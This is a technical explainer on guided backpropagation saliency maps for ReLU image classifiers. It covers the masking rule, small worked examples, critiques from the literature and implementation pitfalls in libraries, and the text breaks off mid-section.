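# Guided backpropagation: how its ReLU rule works and what its saliency maps show

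## Saliency maps, gradients and ReLU units

Guided backpropagation is a method for drawing saliency maps of neural networks that classify images. A saliency map is an array the size of the input image that gives each pixel a score, meant to show how much that pixel affects the network's output. It is displayed as a picture in which high-scoring pixels are bright. The method dates from 2014 and applies to networks built from ReLU units, a standard component of image classifiers. Its pictures are unusually sharp and often show the object's outline clearly. They can also stay almost the same when a user selects a different class or replaces the trained weights of the later layers with random numbers. Researchers disagree about whether the pictures reflect the trained model, the model's architecture or mainly the input image.

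Guided backpropagation makes one small change to the usual calculation of the derivative of a network's output with respect to its input.

### Layers, filters and logits

An image classifier takes in an array of pixel values and returns one number per class. Between the two sit layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer below, adds a constant, and puts the result $z$ through the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With the weights of layer $l$ in a matrix $W_l$ and its constants in a vector $b_l$, the layer computes

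$$z_l = W_l h_{l-1} + b_l, \qquad h_l = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_l),$$

where $h_0$ is the image $x$. Training adjusts the weights and constants.

The ReLU makes depth useful. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) shows that without it, two layers of weighted sums reduce to a single weighted sum. In the book's toy problem of separating points in a disk from points in a surrounding ring, the best straight boundary classifies 74% of the points correctly, while a network with four ReLU units classifies them all correctly.

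Layers near the image are usually convolutional. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch, and units at different positions share one set of weights, called a filter, so the layer in effect slides the filter across the image. A 3-by-3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights (nine each for red, green and blue), regardless of the image's size. In trained networks, the first layer's filters often resemble edge and blob detectors, whatever the task. A convolution is a weighted sum, so the formula above applies, with a matrix $W_l$ that has many zeros and repeats the same few numbers. Max-pooling layers between the convolutions shrink the array by keeping only the largest value in each small window, typically 2 by 2.

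The last layer has no ReLU. Its outputs $S_1, \dots, S_C$ are the logits, the network's raw scores for the $C$ classes, and a function known as softmax turns them into probabilities $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$. Saliency methods usually explain a logit and not a probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the reason while generating images that maximise a class score: the probability of one class can go up merely because the scores of the others go down. The derivative makes the mixing explicit,

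$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x} \right),$$

since every class has a term in it. The bracket also shrinks towards zero as $P_c$ approaches 1, so a map of the probability would fade out for exactly the images the network is surest of.

### The gradient as a product of weights and masks

Backpropagation computes the derivative of $S_c$ with respect to every pixel in one pass from the output back to the image. It uses the chain rule, by which the derivative of a chain of steps is the product of the steps' derivatives. A network like this one has only two kinds of step, weighted sums and ReLUs. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of the weight matrix at each weighted sum and by the ReLU's derivative at each ReLU.

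The derivative of a ReLU is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative. For example, if the input is 2, raising it to 2.01 raises the output by the same 0.01. If the input is −3, raising it to −2.99 leaves the output at 0. The derivative is undefined at exactly zero, where the usual convention, which Simonyan and colleagues follow, is to take 0. Backpropagation therefore multiplies the signal arriving at each ReLU by 1 if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass and by 0 otherwise. The pattern of these ones and zeros is the forward mask. Guided backpropagation keeps this mask and adds a backward mask that depends on the sign of the arriving signal.

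With the forward mask of layer $l$ on the diagonal of a matrix $D_l$, and $w_c$ for the weights that connect the last hidden layer to logit $c$, the whole gradient is

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} = W_1^\top D_1 \, W_2^\top D_2 \cdots W_L^\top D_L \, w_c .$$

The backward pass runs from right to left, starting with the vector $w_c$, which is the only term that depends on the choice of class. The masks depend only on the image and the weights.

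This example uses a network small enough to compute by hand. Its input is an image of two pixels, $x = (1, 2)$, and it has three ReLU units with no bias terms. A applies ReLU to $x_1 + x_2$, B to $x_1 - x_2$ and C to $-x_1 + x_2$. The logit is $2A + 3B - C$, which equals 5.

| Unit | Input | Output | Forward mask | Signal from the logit | Signal after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
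| B | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Sending the last column back through the units' weights gives $2 \cdot (1, 1) - 1 \cdot (-1, 1) = (3, 1)$. Changing the pixels directly confirms this, since raising the first by 0.1 raises the logit from 5 to 5.3, and raising only the second by 0.1 raises it from 5 to 5.1. The negative signal at C passes through unchanged, which is necessary because a third of the first pixel's effect comes from reducing C's output.

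Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the same quantity as a sum over paths from a pixel to the logit. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, times the derivatives of the activation functions it crosses. In a ReLU network those derivatives are all ones and zeros, so a path contributes the product of its weights if every unit on it is active, and zero otherwise. The first pixel above has two active paths, which contribute $1 \cdot 2 = 2$ through A and $(-1) \cdot (-1) = 1$ through C. The path through C has two negative weights but makes a positive contribution, and deep networks contain many such paths.

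Max-pooling acts much like a mask in the backward pass. It sends the entire signal to the position that held the largest value in its window and zero to the others.

As long as no unit switches on or off and no pooling window changes its winner, the network is exactly linear and the product above is exactly its slope. Past the first switch, a different product applies. (In research on adversarial attacks, "gradient masking" means something else: *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses it for defences that leave an attacker without useful gradients.)

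### From gradient to picture

The gradient map is the saliency map made of these derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$, where the size of a pixel's weight naturally measures its importance. Near a given image, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates a deep network's nonlinear score with a linear function whose weights are the gradient. A small change to a pixel therefore affects the score most where the derivative is largest in magnitude.

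There was some reason to think such pixels would lie on the object. Simonyan and colleagues turned their maps into bounding boxes and entered them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where they got 46.4% top-5 error. The winner got 29.9%, but the network behind the maps had learned only from class labels, without object locations.

Turning derivatives into a picture involves several choices that affect what the picture shows. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one for each channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. In PAIR's *Saliency Library*, an open-source package from a Google research group, the grayscale routine sums the absolute values over the channels, clips the result at a chosen percentile and rescales it to between 0 and 1. A second routine keeps the signs and rescales the values to between −1 and 1, for display in two colours.

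Whether to keep the gradient's sign depends on the data. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that absolute values gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs. They suggested this was because a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one, though both are balls. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white. Ancona and colleagues left absolute-value maps out of their comparison because these maps hide the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Clipping is less contentious. A few pixels have far larger derivatives than the rest, and the picture may be almost entirely black unless one caps them (Smilkov and colleagues use the 99th percentile).

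The rescaling throws something away. In its simplest form it divides a map $M$ by its largest absolute value, and for any positive number $a$

$$\frac{aM}{\max |aM|} = \frac{M}{\max |M|},$$

so two maps that differ only by a factor become the same picture. Clipping at a percentile does not help, since the percentile grows by the same factor. Imagine that the gradient for "dog" is a hundred times the gradient for "cat" at every pixel. The dog score is then a hundred times as sensitive to the image, and the two pictures are identical. With absolute values even the gradients $M$ and $-M$ look alike, although a change that raises one score lowers the other.

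Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, also normalise their maps. They concede that this can ignore peculiarities of some methods, but argue that it doesn't affect how people perceive the pictures. That seems right about perception, but comparing normalised pictures can reveal only differences in pattern, not in strength.

### Why gradient maps look noisy

Gradient maps of real networks tend to be grainy, with bright specks scattered over both object and background. Smilkov and colleagues attributed the graininess to derivatives that fluctuate over tiny distances. They moved one image so slightly in a random direction that the start and end looked the same to a person, and the model classified every image in between correctly. The derivatives at a single pixel still changed a great deal, even relative to the largest derivative in the whole map. This is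 expected from the product formula, because whenever a unit's input crosses zero, an entry in some $D_l$ flips and the gradient jumps. Depth seems to worsen the problem. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) found that the gradients of plain feedforward ReLU networks increasingly resemble white noise as layers are added, though its analysis covers networks before training, and the skip connections of residual networks greatly reduce the effect.

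Smilkov and colleagues' remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps of about 50 copies of the image, each with random noise added. This gives cleaner pictures, but they acknowledged that it does not show whether the specks were an artefact or reflected something real about the network.

More recent work leans towards treating the fine-grained variation in gradient maps as a fact about the network. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in how much the corner of their ReLUs was rounded off. The sharper the corner, the more fine-grained variation the gradient maps contained, on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet at two resolutions. They argue that this variation reflects abrupt transitions in the function the network has learned, and that methods that smooth it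 away, including the removal of negative gradient values, explain a smoother substitute for the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls the matter uncertain. The two views can be reconciled, because the derivative may really vary as abruptly as the maps show and may still be a poor guide to what a pixel contributes, since it holds only over an invisibly small change.

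The gradient has a second weakness, saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a feature can matter a lot to a prediction and still have a gradient near zero if the function is flat at that point. For example, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has a value of 1 and a slope of 0 at $x = 2$, yet setting $x$ to 0 lowers the value to 0.

### What people want from a saliency map

People who use saliency maps usually want to explain one class score that one trained model gives to one image. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a monkey and a spoon, where the map for the "monkey" score should concentrate on the monkey and the map for the "spoon" score on the spoon.

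The trained model matters because saliency maps are most often used in practice to catch a network that gets the right answer for the wrong reason. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known demonstration in which a classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It also describes systems for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays that relied on regions outside the lungs.

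Birchfield runs a controlled version with gradient maps, training a small network to separate cats from cars on a set where every car picture has a white square in the corner. The network scores 98% on test images with the square and 63% on images without it. On the images with the square, the brightest point of its gradient map falls inside the square 96% of the time. For a second network, trained without the square, the figure on the same images is 0%, so the difference between the maps comes from the networks' weights.

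A saliency map that depends only on the image can't explain the model's behavior, even if it looks sensible. Looking sensible is weak evidence, because even an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures much like those of some saliency methods. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* states that explanations have no ground truth, so nobody can simply mark a map right or wrong. Adebayo and colleagues propose a more modest check. They test which changes to the model or its training data leave a method's maps unchanged, and reject the method for any task where those changes matter.

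## The guided backpropagation rule, step by step

Guided backpropagation grew out of the deconvnet, a method Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to show which part of an image made a chosen unit respond. The deconvnet relied on a network's pooling layers, and guided backpropagation began as a way to get similar pictures from a network without them.

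### The deconvnet and its switches

A deconvnet runs a trained network in reverse. After an ordinary forward pass, Zeiler and Fergus kept the activation of one unit, set all the others in its layer to zero, and sent the result back towards the image. At each layer, they undid the pooling, applied a ReLU to the signal, and convolved it with the layer's filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

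Max-pooling has no exact inverse because its output does not record where in each window the largest value was. Zeiler and Fergus therefore recorded these positions, which they called switches, during the forward pass and used them during reconstruction to put each value back in its place. They noted that the reconstruction resembles a small piece of the input image because the switches are specific to that image.

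Zeiler and Fergus justified the backward ReLU by analogy with the forward pass, where activations are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either. This argument concerns what a reconstruction should look like, not how much a unit affects the output, but guided backpropagation inherited the step.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that a deconvnet differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLUs. Convolving with a flipped filter is the same as multiplying by the transposed weight matrix, as backpropagation does, and the max-pooling switches send the signal to the same positions as the derivative of max-pooling.

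### A network without pooling

In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues mainly studied whether image classifiers need pooling. They replaced the max-pooling layers with convolutions whose filter moves two positions at a time, which shrinks the array just as well. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, their best such network had an error rate of 9.08% without data augmentation, compared with 9.74% for the version with pooling. A 12-layer network for ImageNet had a top-1 error rate of 41.2%, while the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues had reached 40.7% with about six times as many parameters.

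They then wanted to see what the ImageNet network had learned. Because the network had no pooling, it had no switches, so they could use a deconvnet without reference to any particular image. This showed what units in the first three layers respond to, but it produced no sharp, recognisable structure for higher layers.

Springenberg and colleagues attributed the failure to what the layers learn. A unit in a low layer responds to more or less a single pattern, which one can reconstruct from the weights, but a unit in a high layer responds to many different-looking patterns that no single picture can represent. Reconstruction from a high layer therefore needs information from a specific image, which ordinary backpropagation has in its forward masks. They combined the two methods by setting the signal to zero at every ReLU where either the forward input or the arriving signal is negative. In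 their view, the forward masks replace the switches, and masking by the sign of the arriving signal adds the "guidance" from higher layers that gives the method its name.

"Striving for Simplicity" supports guided backpropagation with visual evidence from a handful of images. To give the deconvnet a fair chance, the paper added 2-by-2 max-pooling to the trained ImageNet network, which supplied switches. Guided backpropagation gave equally good pictures with and without the switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Because adding pooling after training might have handicapped the deconvnet, the paper also tested Caffenet, a standard ImageNet network trained with max-pooling. Guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures. Each top-layer picture started from the most active unit, so the comparison could not show whether a different class would have given a different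 picture. The paper also did not measure whether the highlighted pixels affected the score.

In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi later compared eight backward passes that differed in whether they used switches and in how they handled the ReLUs. A backward ReLU was necessary to recover the edges in the image, and the forward mask made the result sharper. When they dropped the switches and put each pooled value back in the centre of its window, the rule with both masks still gave a recognisable picture, arguably crisper than that of a deconvnet with switches. This supports Springenberg and colleagues' claim that the method can work without switches. It is also an early hint that the backward ReLU strongly affects how the maps look, a point that *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* develops into an account of image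 recovery.

For a while, researchers still usually judged the maps by their sharpness. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) compared several methods on two images and found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest results. They also applied it to four networks, from AlexNet with 41.8% top-1 error to ResNet-101 with 23.4%, and observed that the more accurate networks had more sharply focused maps. They took this as a sign that such maps can help explain why one architecture outperforms another. But the networks also differ in depth and design, either of which could affect sharpness.

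### Three rules for one ReLU

Let $z$ be the input of a ReLU in the forward pass and $R$ the signal that arrives at it from above in the backward pass. The expression $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The three methods pass the following signals down:

$$\text{gradient: } \mathbf{1}[z>0]\,R, \qquad \text{deconvnet: } \mathbf{1}[R>0]\,R, \qquad \text{guided: } \mathbf{1}[z>0]\,\mathbf{1}[R>0]\,R .$$

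With a few numbers put in, the rules give:

| Forward input $z$ | Arriving signal $R$ | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation is the strictest of the three, and passes a signal only when the other two would both pass it.

Guided backpropagation doesn't change the forward pass. The network computes the same activations and logits as usual, with no negative weights or activations removed. The method uses the forward pass only to determine which ReLUs had a positive input.

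The rule extends to a whole network by repetition. Let $R_l$ be the signal that arrives at the ReLUs of layer $l$, and let $B_l$ be a diagonal matrix holding the backward mask, with a one wherever $R_l$ is positive. Starting from $R_L = w_c$, the output weights of the chosen class, the backward pass computes

$$R_{l-1} = W_l^\top D_l B_l R_l$$

for each layer in turn, and $R_0$ is the finished map. Leaving out every $B_l$ gives back the gradient. Leaving out every $D_l$ gives the deconvnet. Unlike the forward masks, the backward masks $B_l$ can change with the class, because each depends on the signal from the layers above.

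### An example with four units

This example uses an image of two pixels, $x = (2, 1)$, and a network with four ReLU units, no bias terms and a single output score. The units apply ReLU to $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ and $-x_1 + x_2$. The score is the sum of their outputs weighted by 1, −2, 1 and 3, which gives $2 - 2 + 1 + 0 = 1$.

| Unit | Weights on the pixels | Forward input $z$ | Arriving signal $R$ | Gradient passes | Deconvnet passes | Guided passes |
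|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Each method then multiplies the signals it passed by the units' weights on the pixels and adds up the results:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient:} \quad & 1\,(1,0) - 2\,(0,1) + 1\,(1,-1) = (2,-3)\\
\text{deconvnet:} \quad & 1\,(1,0) + 1\,(1,-1) + 3\,(-1,1) = (-1,2)\\
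\text{guided:} \quad & 1\,(1,0) + 1\,(1,-1) = (2,-1)
\end{aligned}$$

The gradient correctly predicts the effect of small changes. Raising only the first pixel by 0.1 raises the score from 1 to 1.2, and raising only the second by 0.1 lowers it from 1 to 0.7.

The deconvnet gets both signs wrong. Its map includes unit 4, which has a large positive weight in the score but is switched off for this image, so a small change to either pixel cannot act through it. In guided backpropagation, the forward mask leaves out unit 4. Unit 2 is switched on but lowers the score, so the signal arriving at it is negative. The backward mask removes that signal, and with it two-thirds of the second pixel's effect.

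If we display the gradient map by absolute value, its brightest pixel is on the right, since 3 is larger than 2. In the guided map, the left pixel is twice as bright as the right one.

### What the result is, if not a gradient

In this example, the guided map can still be read as the gradient of a different network: the network without unit 2 has gradient exactly $(2, -1)$ at this image. This reading fails with more layers, because removing units from one layer would change the inputs to the units above and might switch some of them on or off, while guided backpropagation keeps using the masks of the original network. Mahendran and Vedaldi remark that only the ordinary gradient, among their eight backward passes, has an immediate interpretation.

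A gradient depends only on the function a network computes, but a guided map also depends on how the network computes it. For a pixel with positive value $x$, the scores $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ both equal $-x$, so both have a gradient of −1. With the single unit, the guided value is 0 because the rule drops the negative signal. With two units, the rule drops the −3 and keeps the 2, so the map shows a positive value for a pixel that lowers the score.

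Guided backpropagation also makes the backward step nonlinear in the signal. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that in ordinary backpropagation, each layer's backward step is linear in the arriving signal, even if its forward step is nonlinear. The gradient of a difference between two scores is therefore the difference between their gradients. Guided backpropagation still preserves scaling by a positive number, but not addition or a change of sign. If the four-unit network's score is multiplied by −1, the arriving signals become −1, 2, −1 and −3. Only unit 2's signal now gets through, so the guided map is $(0, 2)$, whereas reversing the signs of the original map would give $(-2, 1)$.

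To see why a network scores "cat" above "dog", one can subtract the guided map for "dog" from the guided map for "cat", or make a single guided map of the difference between the two logits. The two procedures give the same result with ordinary gradients but generally not with guided backpropagation, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

Guided backpropagation drops negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass, so its map can differ from a gradient map whose negative values are deleted at the end. The three-unit network of the previous section has a gradient of $(3, 1)$, which deleting negative values would leave unchanged. Its guided map is $(2, 2)$, because the guided rule drops the signal of −1 that reaches unit C. In the ordinary gradient, that signal is multiplied by a negative weight and adds a positive amount to the first value, which clipping the finished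 map would keep. The guided rule removes such contributions at the first ReLU that receives a negative signal.

The guided map can contain negative values, like the −1 in the four-unit example, because the signal passes through the first layer's filters after the last ReLU in the backward pass. These filters have weights of both signs, and no mask follows them.

### The case for dropping negative signals, and what it hides

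Springenberg and colleagues justified the backward mask briefly, saying that negative signals belong to units that reduce the activation one is trying to visualise. Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023) give a fuller argument in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, where they use guided backpropagation to examine a network that detects which way up a photograph is. A pixel can raise a score by helping to activate a feature, or by suppressing a feature that would have lowered the score. In the second case, the pixel is evidence that something is absent. Any photograph lacks far more features than it contains, so Joshi and Guerzhoy prefer a map that shows only evidence for features that are present.

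This is a reasonable argument for making a readable picture, but it is less persuasive if the picture is meant to explain a decision, since a network may well rely on the absence of something. Joshi and Guerzhoy suggest from their maps that the network mistook a wine glass for a light fixture in one upside-down photograph, but they call such interpretations speculative.

They also say that a pixel is prominent only if at least one path from it to the output has only active hidden units and positive partial derivatives. This is correct for pixels with a positive guided value, but the map is not simply a sum over all-positive paths, because the backward mask is applied to the total signal at a unit rather than to each contribution. If a unit receives 3 from one unit above and −1 from another, the total of 2 passes, including the negative contribution. If it receives 3 and −4, nothing passes,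 so the positive path is lost too.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network in which the backward mask hides the inputs' effect on the output. It has two inputs, one hidden unit $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$ and the output $y = 1 - h$. With both inputs at zero, $h$ is 1 and $y$ is 0. Raising the inputs lowers $h$ to 0 and raises $y$ to 1. The inputs are entirely responsible for the output, but they act by removing an inhibition. The backward signal arriving at $h$ is −1, and the mask sets negative signals to zero, so guided backpropagation gives both inputs a score of zero.

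Shrikumar and colleagues discuss the point $i_1 = i_2 = 1$, where the ordinary gradient is also zero because of saturation. The drawback of the backward mask is easier to see at $i_1 = i_2 = 0.25$, where $h$ is still on. The gradient there is correctly $(1, 1)$, but the guided map is still $(0, 0)$.

Another of their networks computes the smaller of two inputs as $i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$. They use it to show that gradients and guided backpropagation both give all the credit to one input. When $i_1 = 5$ and $i_2 = 2$, the two methods credit different inputs. The output is 2, and only small changes to $i_2$ affect it, so the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal at the ReLU and keeps the direct connection from $i_1$, so it gives $(1, 0)$, which credits only the input that has no local effect on the output.

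Toy networks show only that an error is possible. Shrikumar and colleagues also ran two experiments in which evidence against a class mattered. In the first, they trained a network on handwritten digits and tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, by erasing pixels. They ranked the pixels by how much higher a method scored them for the original class than for the target class, and erased up to 157 of the highest-ranked pixels, a fifth of the image. Guided backpropagation did poorly at picking the right pixels, and they suggested this was perhaps because it discards negative gradients.

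In the second experiment, a network had to detect two short patterns in simulated DNA, named GATA1 and TAL1 after the proteins that bind to them. It had one output for each pattern and a third for sequences containing both. Shrikumar and colleagues multiplied the guided values by the input because this worked better than guided values alone. On the output for both patterns, these scores never missed a strong TAL1 match in a sequence that contained both, while gradients multiplied by the input occasionally did. But the guided scores also gave TAL1 positive credit on the output meant to detect only GATA1. So the rule was good at finding patterns the network had detected but bad at showing which output they supported. Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, avoids this problem by comparing each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*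 (2019) proposes *RectGrad*, which instead generalises the guided rule with an adjustable threshold.

### Implementing the rule

Software for training networks already computes the backward pass, so an implementation only has to override the backward step at each ReLU. *tf_keras_vis.utils.model_modifiers*, part of the Keras visualisation library tf-keras-vis, does this in one line. It keeps the activation function but replaces its derivative with the product of the arriving signal and the two masks. The PyTorch version in SignXAI does the same.

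Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, implements guided backpropagation with hooks, which are functions that PyTorch runs when the backward pass reaches a particular component of the network. PyTorch applies the forward mask as usual, and Captum then applies a ReLU to the result to remove the negative signals. For the deconvnet, Captum ignores the forward mask and applies the ReLU to the arriving signal instead. A flag in the code switches between the two methods.

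Module hooks miss any ReLU that the forward code calls as a function. PyTorch provides the ReLU both as a module, which is a named part of the network (`torch.nn.ReLU`), and as a plain function (`torch.nn.functional.relu`). Both compute the same thing, but a module hook can attach only to the module. *How to register hook function for functional form?*, a question on the PyTorch forum, describes this problem in an implementation of guided backpropagation. As of 2026, Captum's *FAQ* still warns that the method will not work properly with functional ReLUs, and that it does not support models compiled with PyTorch's JIT because those models lack hooks. The documentation of MindSpore, Huawei's framework, similarly warns that results will be incorrect unless the network's ReLUs are modules.

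The failure is easy to overlook because the program still returns a map. Every ReLU without a hook keeps its ordinary derivative, so if all the network's ReLUs are functional, Captum returns the plain gradient map as its guided backpropagation result. It prints its usual notice about setting hooks on ReLU activations even if it finds none to hook. Comparing the output with a gradient map reveals a complete failure, since the two will be identical. If only some of the ReLUs are functional, the output is a mixture of the two methods, and the failure is harder to spot.

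Other libraries find the ReLUs in other ways. TorchRay's *Attribution* page describes temporarily patching PyTorch's functions, which also covers functional ReLUs, and calls the results "pseudo-gradients". MONAI, a toolkit for medical imaging, replaces modules whose names contain "relu" with a version that applies both masks, so it misses ReLUs stored under other names. It would also turn a leaky ReLU stored as "leaky_relu" into an ordinary ReLU, which would change the forward pass too.

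### Networks with other components

The rule assumes that each unit is either on or off. Joshi and Guerzhoy note that we can call features activated or suppressed only because a ReLU's output is either positive or zero, and that this would not work for activation functions whose outputs can be positive or negative. Springenberg and colleagues defined the rule only for ReLUs. One of their CIFAR-10 networks used leaky ReLUs, but they made their pictures with the ImageNet networks, which used ordinary ReLUs.

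A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small number such as 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so its derivative for those inputs is 0.01 rather than 0. There are at least three ways to handle a leaky ReLU in guided backpropagation. The first is to backpropagate through it as usual, as Captum does because its hooks attach only to ReLU modules. The second is to set negative backward signals to zero and otherwise use the true derivative. The third is to apply both ReLU masks, which block the backward signal if either it or the unit's input is negative, even though a unit with a negative input still passes on a hundredth of every change. If a user adds the leaky ReLU to the list of activations to override in tf-keras-vis, the library applies both masks.

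The ReLU rule is also difficult to apply to the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in transformers. The GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input, and its derivative changes gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1. The derivative is about 0.42 at an input of −0.1 and about 0.58 at 0.1, but masks made for a ReLU would replace these values with 0 and 1.

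The GELU's derivative is negative for inputs below about −0.75, so the result depends on whether one clips negative signals to zero before or after multiplying by the derivative. At an input of −1, the derivative is about −0.08, so an arriving signal of −1 becomes zero if one clips first and +0.08 if one clips afterwards. The order makes no difference for a ReLU, so the original rule does not determine which order is correct for a GELU.

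Residual networks such as ResNet use ReLUs, and Mahendran and Vedaldi count them among the architectures their backward layers can handle. A residual block adds its input to its output, $y = h + F(h)$, and the backward pass copies the signal at the sum onto both branches. The guided rule filters the copy that goes through $F$, where the ReLUs are. The other copy goes straight to $h$, including its negative values. In the original ResNet design a ReLU follows each addition, so the guided rule still filters this signal once per block. Some later variants have no ReLU on the direct route, so negative signals can pass through many blocks unfiltered.

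Transformers differ even further from the networks the rule was made for. Their attention layers multiply activations by weights computed from the activations themselves, and have no on-off units to mask. In a vision transformer whose only activation function is the GELU, Captum finds no ReLU module and again returns the ordinary gradient. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* page says that the method comes from convolutional networks but can be applied generically. TorchRay's documentation, however, warns that its default of leaving the backward pass of newer layer types unchanged may be inappropriate.

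## What it means to call the maps uniform

"Uniform" can mean that a saliency map has the same value at every pixel, or that it stays the same when something else changes, such as the class it explains, the network's weights or the training labels. A map can be uniform in one of these senses but not another. For example, an edge detector's output varies from pixel to pixel but is the same for every class, set of weights and set of labels, because the detector uses none of them.

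| Claim | What to compare | Result if the claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| Same value at every pixel | The pixels of one map, before rescaling | Standard deviation of 0 |
| Same map for every class | Maps of two logits, for one image and one network | Similarity of 1 |
| Same map whatever the weights | Maps before and after random numbers replace trained weights | Similarity of 1 |
| Same map whatever the labels | Maps from a network trained on the true labels and one trained on shuffled labels | Similarity of 1 |

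The usual similarity measures are the correlation between the two maps' pixel values and the structural similarity index (SSIM), a score of how alike two images look. Correlation ignores scale, so a map has a correlation of 1 with a copy of itself in which every value is doubled.

There is strong evidence that a guided backpropagation map barely changes with the class or the weights of the later layers. There is less evidence about labels. The maps normally keep much of the image's structure, so they are far from flat, but the rule can produce a blank map.

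### When the map is zero everywhere

The backward pass starts with $w_c$, the weights from the last hidden layer to the chosen logit. If every active unit in that layer has a negative weight, the two masks set the whole signal to zero, and the map is zero at every pixel.

A network with two pixels, three ReLU units and two logits is enough to show this. The image is $x = (2, 1)$, and units A, B and C apply ReLU to $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ and $-x_1 + x_2$.

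| Unit | Forward input | Weight to "cat" | Weight to "dog" | Guided signal for "cat" | Guided signal for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The cat logit is 7 and the dog logit is −5. The guided map for "cat" is $2(1,1) + 1(1,-1) = (3, 1)$, the same as the gradient map. For "dog", the backward mask blocks A and B and the forward mask blocks C, so the guided map is $(0, 0)$. The gradient map for "dog" is $-1(1,1) - 2(1,-1) = (-3, 1)$. It correctly predicts that increasing the first pixel by 0.1 lowers the dog logit to −5.3 and increasing the second by 0.1 raises it to −4.9.

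This example is a counterexample to the claim about classes, because switching from "cat" to "dog" replaces a picture with a flat map.

The signal can also become zero at any lower layer where every active unit receives a negative or zero signal. If a whole layer is inactive, the forward masks alone stop the signal, so the gradient map is blank too. A program that rescales a map by its largest value has to handle blank maps separately to avoid dividing zero by zero.

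Blank maps should be rare in large networks. If each weight were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, ten active units would all have negative weights to a given logit about one time in a thousand, and the last hidden layer of an image classifier usually has hundreds or thousands of units. This estimate is too low for classes with very low scores, because negative weights from active units make a score low. Partly blank maps are common, however. Joshi and Guerzhoy point out that a guided map has many more zero-valued pixels than the gradient map of the same output.

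### Changing the neuron but not the image

Mahendran and Vedaldi examined in 2016 whether these pictures depend on the neuron they are supposed to explain. They treated each method as a reversed network that runs from the output back to the image. A forward layer turns its input $x$ into an output $y$ and also records some auxiliary information $r$. The matching reversed layer takes the signal $\hat{y}$ from above, together with $r$, and returns a signal $\hat{x}$ for the layer below:

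$$\text{forward: } x \mapsto (y, r), \qquad \text{reversed: } (\hat{y}, r) \mapsto \hat{x}.$$

They call $r$ "bottleneck information" because it contains much less than $x$ does. A convolution is linear, so its reversed layer needs no such information. For a ReLU, $r$ is the forward mask, and for max-pooling it is the switch settings. The finished map is therefore a function of the vector $e$, which selects a neuron, and $r$, the masks and switches from the image's forward pass.

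They compared four ways of reversing a ReLU:

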